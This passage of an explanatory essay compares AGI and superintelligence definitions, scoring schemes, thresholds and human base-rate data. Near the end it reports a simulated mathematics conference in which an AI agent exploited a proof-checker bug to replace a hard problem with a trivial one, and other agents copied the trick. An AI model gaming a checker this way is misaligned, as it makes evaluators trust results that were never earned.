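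For the second score, evaluators teach the system new facts and procedures, then test it without tools in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later. The score is its accuracy in the later tests divided by its accuracy just after the lesson. This can overstate what the system has retained. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time before the lesson and 90% just after it. If it forgets the whole lesson, its accuracy returns to 60% and it still scores 60/90, or 0.67. Evaluators could avoid the problem by subtracting the accuracy it had before the lesson.

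For the third score, the system gets about five attempts at a difficult task, with brief feedback after each. A system whose error rate falls steadily from 80% to 20% scores 0.75. Getting worse between attempts lowers the score.

Reynolds uses the weighted ability score and the stability index together to define three tiers of regulation:

| Tier | Ability score | Stability index | Further condition | Consequences |
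|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | None | Quarterly assessments, transparency reports |
| B | Above 75% | Above 0.85 | More than 0.7 for retention after three days | Independent safety audits, outside attempts to break the system |
| C, "General-Purpose" | Above 90% | Above 0.9 | Each of the three stability scores above a level based on people | Deployment restrictions, alignment tests |

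The tiers set minimums for total ability and for stability, but not for each ability. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would have an ability score of 93%, but would fail every tier because it retains nothing. A system that lacked only hearing would score 92% and could be in Tier C if it was stable. Requiring lasting memory but not hearing is defensible, although Reynolds doesn't present it as a choice.

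The correlation can penalize systems that score high on every ability. If all ten scores are close to 95%, the profile is almost flat, and small random changes between sessions could reduce the correlation to about zero. The persistence score would then be 0.5, and the stability index could not exceed 0.79 even with perfect retention and self-correction. The system that couldn't hear would keep a high correlation, because its one very low score would recur in every session. It could therefore reach Tier C while an evenly capable system missed it. Reynolds suggests cosine similarity as an additional check. Using it as the main measure would solve the problem, because two flat profiles at the same level have a cosine similarity close to 1.

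He also offers a practical way to settle the dispute over workarounds, such as giving a forgetful model a searchable archive. Evaluators test the system with its aids intact, then with damaged aids, then with none. One of his hypothetical systems scores 80%, 70% and 65%, so the archive is improving an ability it already has. Another scores 80%, 45% and 20%, which suggests that the archive was supplying most of the ability. This test measures how much a system depends on its aids, but people who think reliable aids should count could reasonably reply that nobody intends to remove the archive.

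### Where the numbers come from

None of these thresholds comes from data. Chojecki describes his as defaults that particular fields may tighten over time. He planned a benchmark to go with the scale but released no tasks or code, and he tested no real systems. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* gives no threshold values and analyzes no datasets. Reynolds calls his thresholds illustrative and says regulators should set them only after seeing scores from many different models.

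Chojecki simulates four types of system, using numbers he says are synthetic. The "Self-Improving" system meets every AAI-2 threshold. The "Orchestrator", which he describes as approaching AAI-3, misses eight of the nine AAI-3 thresholds, most of them narrowly.

Some of the simulated results don't follow from his formula. Two of the four systems score zero for self-revision, which should make their AAI-Index zero, but he lists them at 0.13 and 0.40. He lists the Self-Improving system at 0.47, but the formula gives 0.43. Both 0.40 and 0.47 match an ordinary average of the nine scores, the kind of average that his index is meant to replace.

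Another two thresholds conflict, which a trial on one real system would have exposed. Before promoting a system to AAI-2 or AAI-3, evaluators may require that at least 85% of the items it retrieves are correct and at most 5% are false. Chojecki defines the second figure as 100% minus the first, so a system that meets the 5% limit must retrieve at least 95% correct items, which makes the 85% threshold redundant.

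More consistent numbers would still need a justification. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests that measure how well people use AI, considers similar rules under which a candidate must pass every part. It says that before anyone uses such a rule for important decisions, researchers should justify the thresholds, check that scoring is consistent, examine who wrongly passes or fails, and find out whether the rule works better than a simpler one. None of the studies it reviews tested a full set of such thresholds. Nobody has taken these steps for the AAI scale either, so there is no evidence that a system with 0.85 for memory can do a job that one with 0.80 can't.

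In his 2026 paper on benchmark inferences, Reynolds argues that the people who will bear the consequences must choose the threshold. His example is an invented law firm that accepts errors in fewer than 3% of the legal memos its lawyers have reviewed. The firm also rejects the AI system for any type of work in which a citation to a nonexistent source survives the review, however good the other memos are. With one faulty memo in 200, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2.35%, and the system passes. With two, the upper limit is 3.11%, and Reynolds calls the result "unresolved" because the firm doesn't have enough evidence to pass or fail the system. AGI evaluators could use the same category for a system whose score is within the margin of error of a threshold.

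### What self-improvement and cost do to the meaning of "AGI"

Chojecki's choice of axes changes the concept of AGI more than his choice of numbers does. A model could match the best professionals at every cognitive task and still be an AAI-1 if its developer doesn't let it modify itself. The developer might have good reason not to, since a system that rewrites itself is harder to test and control. If the developer removed the restriction, the model could go from AAI-1 to AAI-4 within weeks, although it was just as capable of the work beforehand.

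The best argument for the requirement is that a system with fixed skills becomes less useful as software changes. Legg also thinks a machine must be able to learn a new job before it counts as even a minimal AGI. But learning a job is a weaker condition than a positive $\kappa$, since an accountant can learn a new employer's procedures every few years without becoming more capable overall. A maintenance test and a learning test would address the practical concern without making constant improvement part of the definition.

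The economic axis makes the label depend on prices. System E scores 0.85 for tasks completed per dollar. Assuming a lower anchor of zero, doubling its electricity and computing costs would reduce that score to about 0.43, below even the AAI-3 minimum, though the system could do the same work. Reynolds treats economic value as a separate question from generality, since a generally intelligent system might cost too much to run, while a narrow protein-folding program could be very valuable. Morris and colleagues leave out actual deployment for a related reason. *Defining AI Agents* reports that legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use.

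Chojecki, however, defines AGI by practical results, which depend partly on cost. An employer won't replace a team with a system that does the same work at ten times the price, and a forecast of AI's effect on jobs would go wrong if it ignored cost.

Using one label for both purposes causes difficulty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as achieving it, such as performance on tasks, a psychological profile or the replacement of workers. It then applies them to the claim that the generative AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. The performance definitions supported the claim, the psychological ones did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. AAI-4 requires success by several of these standards at once, so a system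 can miss it because it forgets things, because it has stopped improving or because it is expensive. A regulator or buyer would need to respond very differently to each of these failures, and to tell them apart would have to look at the separate axis scores that Chojecki requires evaluators to publish with the level.

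## The 2026 ten-faculty framework, and how people would score

Chojecki set his thresholds without testing any people or AI systems. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed giving an AI system and a large sample of adults the same tests, then reporting the percentage of adults the system outperformed on each of ten abilities. Their paper, "Measuring Progress Toward AGI", has no stages or pass mark, but it does say what it would mean for a system to be above the human median on all ten abilities, or below it on even one. Those statements work much like a minimum-profile rule, and most healthy adults would fail it.

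### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues call the abilities faculties. The first eight in the table are basic, and the last two combine several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions, such as controlling a computer |
| Attention | Staying focused, ignoring distractions, noticing unexpected changes |
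| Learning | Acquiring concepts, skills and languages from instruction, practice, rewards or watching others |
| Memory | Knowing facts about the world and keeping new information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back a response, switching between ways of thinking |
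| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions to problems in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

The list draws on psychology and neuroscience generally, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues started from CHC theory. Some of the differences would change a system's lowest score. Hendrycks and colleagues score vision and hearing separately, but this framework puts both under perception, so a deaf system with excellent vision could still do well there if evaluators averaged the results. Burnell and colleagues think a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and recommend measuring it across all the tests. They do count metacognition as a faculty. A model that can't tell when it is likely to be wrong might lose four of the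 AGI Score's 100 points for making up facts, but here it could score very low on a whole faculty.

Memory and learning are hard to separate, but they can fail in different ways. A system that remembers an old fact perfectly but can't replace it with a correction has a learning problem, while one that accepts the correction but has lost it a week later has a memory problem.

### The testing protocol

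Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, and the questions should be private so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data. The tasks should vary in format and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.

In the second stage, evaluators give people the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. For each faculty, they then place the system's score on the distribution of human scores, which produces a profile of ten percentiles.

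Burnell and colleagues would test a complete system, including its built-in tools, because, they argue, developers often don't disclose how a system works and its parts may be impossible to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, switch external tools off. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the score measures its searching rather than its memory. They would settle this test by test, but ask that people at least get the same tools.

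Many of the tests the framework needs don't exist yet. Useful tests exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but many of the best are public, so developers may have trained their models on them. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The profiles in the paper describe three hypothetical systems.

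### What one weak faculty shows

Burnell and colleagues interpret three kinds of profile:

- **Below the median on one or more faculties:** the system has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations.
- **Above the median on all ten:** it can match the abilities of at least half the sample and will probably do well in many real situations.
- **At the 99th percentile on all ten:** it can match almost anyone in the sample. Even then they would want further checks, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

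They considered a stronger test, in which the system must match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but the error margin on a maximum is hard to estimate.

The 2026 paper's strongest claim is that a system which lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. The paper also predicts that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will struggle in complicated dealings with people, but it says researchers still have to demonstrate these links. It recommends that developers also test a system on the actual work it will do, because high percentiles in all ten faculties can't replace such tests.

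The claim about generality depends on what counts as lagging behind humans. If a system lags whenever it scores below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties, nearly all people would lag too.

### The OECD's nine scales

*Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contains a different kind of profile. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy, released nine scales in June 2025, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Experts judged the highest level at which AI performed reliably instead of calculating percentiles, and they used test results where these existed.

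The table gives the ratings that the OECD published for seven of the scales. The other two, manipulation and robotic intelligence, concern robots.

| Scale | Rating | What level 5 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Command of tone and humor; learning any language from little data |
| Social interaction | 2 | Fitting into any social setting, with unlimited social memory |
| Problem solving | 2 for planning programs; language models between 1 and 3 | Solving messy problems that cross several fields and involve people |
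| Creativity | 3 | Work as good as that of world-class creators |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | Managing long tasks, including when to delegate or give up |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Adapting in real time by combining several kinds of memory |
| Vision | 3 | Seeing as well as people do in all conditions |

The OECD finalized these ratings in November 2024. They describe the whole field, and no single system had this profile. The examples behind the ratings include ChatGPT for language, the game-playing program AlphaZero for creativity, and the vision systems of advanced self-driving cars. Using the lowest rating as an overall stage would therefore not classify any actual system.

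The OECD also does not combine the ratings into a stage. It suggests that level 5 on all the scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, which is a minimum-profile rule with a single threshold. Most people would fall far below that threshold on at least the creativity scale. The OECD puts the general population's creativity at level 4, and its examples for level 5 include an internationally bestselling autobiography and a fashion style that dominates the market. Level 5 for vision is ordinary human eyesight. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and it plans to make them more consistent.

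A profile can also be useful without an overall stage. In a 2026 working paper, the OECD compares AI's ratings with the abilities each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that need judgment, responsibility and an understanding of other people. An employer hiring for a particular job can ignore abilities the job doesn't use, but those abilities still matter when deciding whether a system is an AGI.

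### One person in eleven

Suppose a minimum-profile rule requires people to be at or above the median on ten abilities. Half of them pass on any one ability. If the abilities were independent, the share who passed on all ten would be

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

In fact, people's abilities are correlated. A simple model gives each person a general component $G$, which counts towards every ability, and a separate component $S_i$ for each ability $i$, so their score on ability $i$ is $G + S_i$. If the components are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, half of the variance in each score comes from $G$, and any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5.

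A person is at or above the median on ability $i$ if $G + S_i \ge 0$, which is the same as $S_i \ge -G$. To pass on all ten, the person needs $-G$ to be the smallest of these eleven numbers:

$$-G,\; S_1,\; S_2,\; \ldots,\; S_{10}.$$

Because a bell curve centered on zero is symmetrical, $-G$ has the same distribution as each $S_i$. All eleven numbers are therefore equally likely to be the smallest, so $-G$ is the smallest with probability 1 in 11.

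The correlation makes passing about 93 times more likely, but ten people in eleven still fail. Even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.8, only about 23% of people would pass. With a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 600 is at or above the 90th percentile on all ten abilities, and about one in 100,000 at or above the 99th. A sample of several thousand people would probably include nobody with the third profile that Burnell and colleagues describe.

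A much lower threshold also excludes a lot of people. If passing only requires scoring above the bottom tenth on every ability, about 40% of people fail when the correlation between abilities is 0.5, and 65% fail when the abilities are independent.

### Results from healthy adults

Uneven scores matter to clinicians, who could mistake one low score for a sign of disease. In *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults*, Iverson and Karr (2021) analyzed the test results of 730 American adults who reported no neurological, psychiatric or developmental condition. The five tests measured working memory, memory for a sequence of pictures, processing speed, the ability to ignore distractions and the ability to switch between rules. Each score compared the person with others of the same age.

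| Minimum on every one of the five tests | All 730 adults | The 292 with at least 16 years of education |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 2nd percentile | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Above the 5th | 81.1% | 85.3% |
| Above the 16th | 57.1% | 64.0% |
| Above the 25th | 37.7% | 45.9% |
| At or above the 50th | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| At or above the 75th | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| At or above the 91st | 0.1% (one person) | 0.3% (one person) |

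If scores on the five tests were independent, 3% of people would score at or above the median on all five, and with a correlation of 0.5, 17% would. The observed share was 11.9%, which matches the simple model with a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, about 5% of people, or one in 21, would reach the median on all of ten tests. Even among the 73 people with the best vocabulary and reading scores, taken here as a sign of high general ability, only 28.8% reached the median on all five tests.

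Another 9.3% of the 730 were below the median on every test. A machine exactly at the median on all five tests would beat those people on every test, and 11.9% of the sample would equal or beat the machine on every test. The other 79% would do better than the machine on some tests and worse on others. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above every median matches at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately but not of whole profiles.

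Other groups show the same unevenness. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* reports that half of the children and adolescents who took a version of these five tests had at least one score at or below the 16th percentile. In *Examining Test-Retest Reliability and Reliable Change for Cognition Endpoints*, which used more tests, 39.7% of healthy volunteers from the community had at least one score at or below the 5th percentile. In *Intraindividual neuropsychological test variability*, no healthy adult had scores that all lay within one standard deviation of each other.

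In *Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* (2015), Mistridis, Egli and colleagues gave 1,081 healthy older people in Basel a set of tests that produces ten scores, mostly for memory. One in ten had at least one score at or below the 1st percentile, and about one in eight had six or more in the bottom quarter. The researchers also defined six warning signs that would each apply to roughly 10% of healthy people, such as four or more scores at or below the 10th percentile. When they applied all six, 22% of the healthy sample had at least one. Each added sign caught some people the others missed, and the same would happen to AI systems under a scheme with many separate conditions.

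Some of the low scores were early signs of illness. Mistridis and colleagues compared 26 participants who developed Alzheimer's dementia years later with 26 similar people who stayed healthy. At the first session, when everyone seemed well, 54% of the first group had at least one warning sign, compared with 19% of the second. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a low score as noise just because low scores are common.

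These results count against requiring the median on every faculty, but not against minimums in general. Someone at the 10th percentile for memory forgets more than most people, but still learns colleagues' names and remembers last week's meeting. GPT-5 scored zero on every test of lasting memory. A threshold near the bottom of the human range would separate the two, whereas a median threshold fails both. The lower threshold would also avoid the awkward conclusion, which some critics of the term AGI accept, that people aren't generally intelligent either.

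### Which people to compare with

Burnell and colleagues limit their sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education because real work uses knowledge that people usually acquire at school and develop as adults. This restriction would matter little in the American data, where only 68 of the 730 adults had less than 12 years of education. Leaving them out raises the share at or above the general median on all five tests from 11.9% to about 12.7%. The restriction would matter much more in a country where most adults did not finish secondary school. The protocol doesn't specify a country, so two teams could follow it correctly and give the same system different percentiles.

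Restricting the sample to graduates would raise the medians further. Graduates were nearly twice as likely as people with exactly 12 years of education to reach the general median on all five tests (17.8% against 9.2%). A system that scores just above the median for all adults could easily be below the median for graduates, who are closer to Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult". Comparing a system on each task only with people skilled at that task, as Morris and colleagues do, is stricter still.

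Iverson and Karr compare a 75-year-old with other people of about 75, but an AI system has no age to match. Older adults tend to do worse on tests of speed and new learning, so a sample of all adults sets a lower median on those tests than a sample of 25-year-olds. An aging population would lower that median further, and a system could move from below it to above it without changing. Publishing results for several age groups would make such shifts visible.

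### Measurement error

The calculations so far have treated test scores as exact. If a qualified system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time. With a 99% chance on each, it passes all ten about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance overall requires about 99.5% on each. Suppose each threshold is 60 points and each measurement has a standard error of three points. A system whose true score is exactly 60 on every ability passes each test half the time, so it passes all ten about once in 1,024 attempts. To have a 95% chance of passing all ten, it needs a true score of nearly 68 on every ability, so the pass-all rule in practice raises the threshold by almost eight points.

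Medical schools face the same problem, since their exams have many parts and they need to know that a graduate is safe. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* reports that educators often feel strongly that a student should pass every part, but statistical analysis tends to show that decisions based on a total are more reliable. Errors in different parts partly cancel in a total. Under a pass-all rule, one unlucky result is enough to fail a candidate, and good luck on other parts can't make up for it.

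An exam for 13 trainee surgeons shows how much the rule can matter. Trainees carried out a simulated operation at each of eight stations. According to *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, nine trainees reached the overall pass mark, including all seven senior trainees, but only one passed every station. Just four trainees passed each of the two hardest stations, so requiring a pass at both would alone have failed at least nine of the 13. Without more evidence, it is impossible to tell whether the senior trainees had dangerous gaps or the pass marks for those two stations were too high.

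Small changes to pass marks also matter more under a strict rule. A common method of setting pass marks assumes that examiners see equal steps between grades such as "borderline" and "clear pass". *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* tested this assumption in a survey of 120 examiners and found that it did not hold. Correcting for this raised the pass marks at all 94 stations studied. The overall pass mark rose by about one percentage point, which affected few students because few had totals close to it. The effect can be larger where students must also pass a set number of stations, because each student has many station scores, any of which may be close to its pass mark.

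### Retests, lower minimums and error margins

Retesting is the most obvious remedy, but how well it works depends on the details. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of passing a test if it meets the threshold and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The table compares a system that meets all ten thresholds with one that meets nine.

| Procedure | Meets all ten: chance of passing | Meets nine: chance of passing |
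|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each test | 60% | 3% |
| A second attempt at any failed test | 98% | 10% |
| Three attempts at every test, with two passes needed | 93% | 0.7% |

A second chance after each failure makes the qualified system much more likely to pass, but it also triples the unqualified system's chance of passing. Testing everything three times reduces both kinds of error but triples the work. Which error matters more depends on the consequences. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* points out that wrongly failing a medical student wastes time and may end a career, while wrongly passing one may endanger patients.

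The attempts must also use new questions, because a developer could train a system on questions from the first attempt. In *Examining Test-Retest Reliability and Reliable Change for Cognition Endpoints*, people generally had fewer low scores when they retook the tests three months later, which may reflect practice as well as better luck.

Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty, and repeating a test reduces only one of them, the random variation in a system's answers. The other two are poor tasks, such as badly worded prompts, and tests that measure something other than the intended faculty. For example, a reasoning test that depends on reading a blurry diagram will underestimate the reasoning of a system with poor vision however often evaluators repeat it, so they would need a different test.

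Another remedy is to combine low minimums on each test with a higher requirement for the total. For example, a rule could require a total at or above the median total and every score above the 2nd percentile. Half of people would meet the first condition by definition. In the American sample, 8.8% failed the second, so at least 41% would meet both, compared with the 11.9% who reached the median on all five tests. A system with no lasting memory would still fail, because its memory score would be below the 2nd percentile.

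The extra condition has to be strict enough to change who passes. The surgical exam was also scored under a rule that required trainees to reach the overall pass mark and pass at least half of the stations, and the same nine trainees passed as with the overall mark alone. A similar rule for AI, requiring a high enough total and a pass in five of the ten faculties, would let a system pass with no memory at all.

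Evaluators can also report an error margin for each percentile and withhold a verdict when the margin includes the threshold, which is how Reynolds arrives at his "unresolved" category. The margin has to account for uncertainty in the human results as well as the system's. In a sample of 730 adults, only about seven are above the 99th percentile on any given test. If two of them had been ill on the day, the threshold would move, and a system near it could move into or out of the top 1% with the same answers.

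## Where super-AGI would begin

Testing a few hundred adults provides little information about the top 1% of people and none about performance beyond theirs, where super-AGI would begin. Different schemes place the threshold above every individual person, above teams of experts, or above whole organizations.

### Above every person

The simplest criterion for super-AGI is Level 5 of the 2023 grid, superhuman performance, which Morris and colleagues define as outperforming 100% of humans. A narrow system can reach this level on a single task, as AlphaFold does by predicting protein structures better than the world's top scientists. A general system that reaches it on a wide range of tasks is an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The best person differs from task to task, so an ASI would have to beat the best chess player at chess and the best novelist at writing novels.

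Morris and colleagues add that an ASI might have skills no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Any success at such a task beats every human by definition. This could make the label easier to earn, because a system must reach a given performance on only "most" tasks. Suppose the required share is 90%. A system that is superhuman at 85 of 100 human tasks fails. If testers add 50 non-human tasks and the system can do them all, it qualifies with 135 out of 150, exactly 90%, despite having the same 15 weaknesses.

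### Above expert teams, by a set margin

Chojecki uses a statistical test for AAI-5, the top of his scale. Evaluators compare the system with vetted teams of human experts under the same conditions and price limits. If $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the system's and the experts' work on a family of tasks $F_i$, the system's margin is

$$m(F_i) = \frac{q_A(F_i) - q_H(F_i)}{\sigma_\Delta(F_i)}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta(F_i) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } q_A(t) - q_H(t)}{\sqrt{|F_i|}},$$

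where $t$ runs over the $|F_i|$ tasks in the family. The system is superhuman in that family if $m(F_i) \ge \zeta$, a value that evaluators publish in advance. Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage, $\Gamma$, is the share of families in which the system passes.

AAI-5 has six conditions, and a system must meet all of them on the same tests:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coverage | $\Gamma \ge 0.95$, with $m(F_i) \ge \zeta$ for every family |
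| Self-improvement that doesn't slow down | $d^2g(C)/dR^2 \ge 0$ in at least 80% of families, and at least $-\gamma$ (a small allowed slowdown) in the rest |
| Other axes | At least 0.9 for coordination, world model and, for robots, embodiment |
| Cost | At least 0.9 for economic throughput, under common price caps |
| Innovation | $\min(1,\ \alpha_{\text{tool}}\lambda_{\text{tool}} + \alpha_{\text{rev}}\lambda_{\text{rev}}) \ge 0.8$ |
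| Two leaps beyond AAI-4 | An AAI-Index at least two fixed steps above its AAI-4 value |

Here $C$ is the AAI-Index, $R$ is the resources the agent has used, and $g$ stretches the scale near the maximum so that gains there count for more. The two $\lambda$ terms are the rates at which the system adopts new tools and makes successful changes to itself, and each $\alpha$ converts a rate into points. For the last condition, Chojecki gives an example in which each step divides the distance to a perfect index by about 2.7. A system that entered AAI-4 with an index of 0.79 would then have to reach 0.97, while one that entered with 0.95 would have to reach 0.993.

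The first condition requires a system to pass in every family, which makes its coverage 1 and the figure of 0.95 redundant. Chojecki notices this and keeps the figure as a reminder, but his proof that systems will reach AAI-5 relies on passes in only 95% of families, which would allow one complete failure among 20 families.

The margin also measures how certain the system's advantage is, not how large. Suppose a system beats the experts by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. Its margin is 0.5 with 25 tasks in the family and 2 with 400, so evaluators could make a trivial lead count as superhuman by adding tasks. Chojecki also lets evaluators use the best automated system in place of human experts as the comparison. Two excellent systems that perform equally well could then keep each other out of AAI-5.

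### Above an organization

*From AGI to ASI* sets the highest of the three thresholds, although two of its authors, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, also worked on the 2023 grid. It requires an ASI to outperform the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people could do on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. The group can be any size. On tasks that people can't usefully share, such as a fast game of chess, the ASI is still compared with the best individual.

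In the paper's more concrete version, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must be at least about ten times faster. The date matters because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, the experts could in principle build an ASI and give it the problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more broadly to measuring machines against humans, because people differ in their access to tools and there is no agreed set of tasks or budget for the comparison. Fixing the year addresses the difference in tools, but the tasks would still have to be agreed.

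An even higher threshold would be "human obsolescence", reached when a system does almost as well alone as with help from a large group of people. *From AGI to ASI* rejects this definition, partly because people would still have to steer such a system towards results they found worthwhile.

The organization yardstick leaves a wide gap between AGI and ASI. The paper uses "AGI" for a system at the human median on most cognitive tasks, so a system that only matches experts across the board falls in that gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes something close to this as "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Aguirre would call it full AGI. On the 2023 grid, it would be an ASI if it exceeded the best people on enough tasks, and just short of one if it only matched them.

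### Why "all" matters most at the top

Software already outperforms humans at chess, Go and predicting protein structures. Super-AGI differs from these programs in its breadth, so a definition that relaxes the breadth requirement far enough will classify a chess engine as super-AGI. The same relaxation is less of a problem for emergent AGI, where it admits general systems with a few more gaps in their abilities.

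A gap in ability also matters more at the super-AGI level, because people have to fill it at human speed. Suppose a system lacks an ability needed for a fifth of a project, so people must do that part. Even if the system does the rest instantly, the project can go only five times faster than before. That is half the speed *From AGI to ASI* requires, and improving the system's other abilities cannot raise it.

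However, no system can literally be "better than everyone at everything." Nobody can beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Chojecki's test has the same problem in any family where the experts already do perfect work. Quality is capped at 1, so the system's lead can't be above zero and it can never reach AAI-5. A workable rule would require a system to be at least as good as the best people on every ability, and better wherever there is room to improve.

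Others would drop the human list altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes aiming for AI that can adapt to whatever is important, whether or not humans can do it. This may be a better target for researchers, but an employer or a government could no longer tell from the label whether the system still needed people for anything.

### The Riemann hypothesis

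On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified the proof the next day.

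Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an easier counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov's method uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he was not yet expert in the parts it had supplied.

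A hypothetical System F can do mathematics at this level by itself, but it has poor social judgment and can't remember anything from one day to the next. On the 2023 grid, F could be a Superhuman Narrow AI for mathematics. Its general level would depend on how well it did all its other tasks, and might be only Emerging AGI.

F scores surprisingly low under Chojecki's formula. Suppose the mathematics family has 20 problems, and F solves one that no expert team can, while F and the expert teams tie on the other 19. F's margin is 1, and it would still be 1 if the family had 200 problems. F would need four such solutions to exceed 2, however famous the first one was. Even then, F would have passed only one family out of perhaps 20, for a coverage of 0.05. F's memory would keep it below AAI-2 regardless of these scores.

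*From AGI to ASI* rules out systems that are superhuman in a single domain, so F isn't an ASI there either. It is harder to say whether the Riemann proof meets the organization yardstick within mathematics. The work was easily fast enough, since Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* reports that it took about six weeks, and ten years is almost 90 times as long. But tens of thousands of experts have never spent ten years on this problem. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that many specialists spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear path to a solution. The proof therefore surpasses what mathematicians had achieved in 167 years, but it may not surpass what that many experts could have achieved by working on the problem for ten.

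The real proof, unlike F's, also had a human guide. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced a different new result. The later success might be due to Alpöge's approach, to a better model or to both. Only a trial of the same model without him could show which, and a claim of super-AGI would need such a trial in every field.

### Measuring above the ceiling

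Once a system answers every question on a test correctly, the test can't measure any further ability. *From AGI to ASI* reports that models are approaching human level on demanding tests of expert knowledge, software engineering and advanced mathematics, and that no practical benchmark yet measures *general* ability above human level. Chojecki's axes have the same limit, so if the upper anchor is an expert team, a system that equals the team and one that does twice as well both score 1.

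Harder questions would raise a test's ceiling, but human results would still not show how far above people a system stands. If a system outperforms all 1,000 people in a sample, evaluators can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of people would do better. Among a million people with the skill, that could still be 3,000. To show that a system beats everyone, evaluators have to find the best performers, which is possible in chess but very difficult in negotiation or management.

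Contests between AI systems avoid some of these problems, and *From AGI to ASI* lists them among its suggestions for new benchmarks. In the rating system used for chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much in games between them. If one program is rated 400 points above the human champion, and a newer program is rated 400 points above the first, the newer one is 800 points above the champion without having played them. However, the method only works for tasks with a winner and a loser, and a rating in one game is no evidence of ability in another. Other suggestions include using AI to set problems for AI, testing how well systems compress data, and measuring their effect on economic productivity.

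Nobody can apply the organization yardstick in an experiment. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that it would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks". A rough substitute is to test whether an AI could reproduce past discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed asking whether an AI with only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could arrive at general relativity. That would be a severe test of originality, but it would largely compare the AI with one exceptional person in one science.

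Evaluators must also be able to recognize a correct answer that they couldn't have produced. *From AGI to ASI* describes a simulated mathematics conference in which an AI agent found a bug in the automated proof checker. The bug let the agent replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Reviewers of the Riemann proof guarded against this by using two independent tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, IBTimes Australia reports. Experts could therefore accept the proof before any of them fully understood it. No such checker exists for a diplomatic strategy or a diagnosis, so under a minimum-profile rule, a system couldn't be labeled super-AGI until evaluators had verified the abilities that are hardest to check.

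### Can full AGI be a separate stage?

A system with uneven abilities might pass its last full-AGI threshold when its other abilities are already superhuman. It would then count as full AGI only briefly before qualifying as super-AGI.

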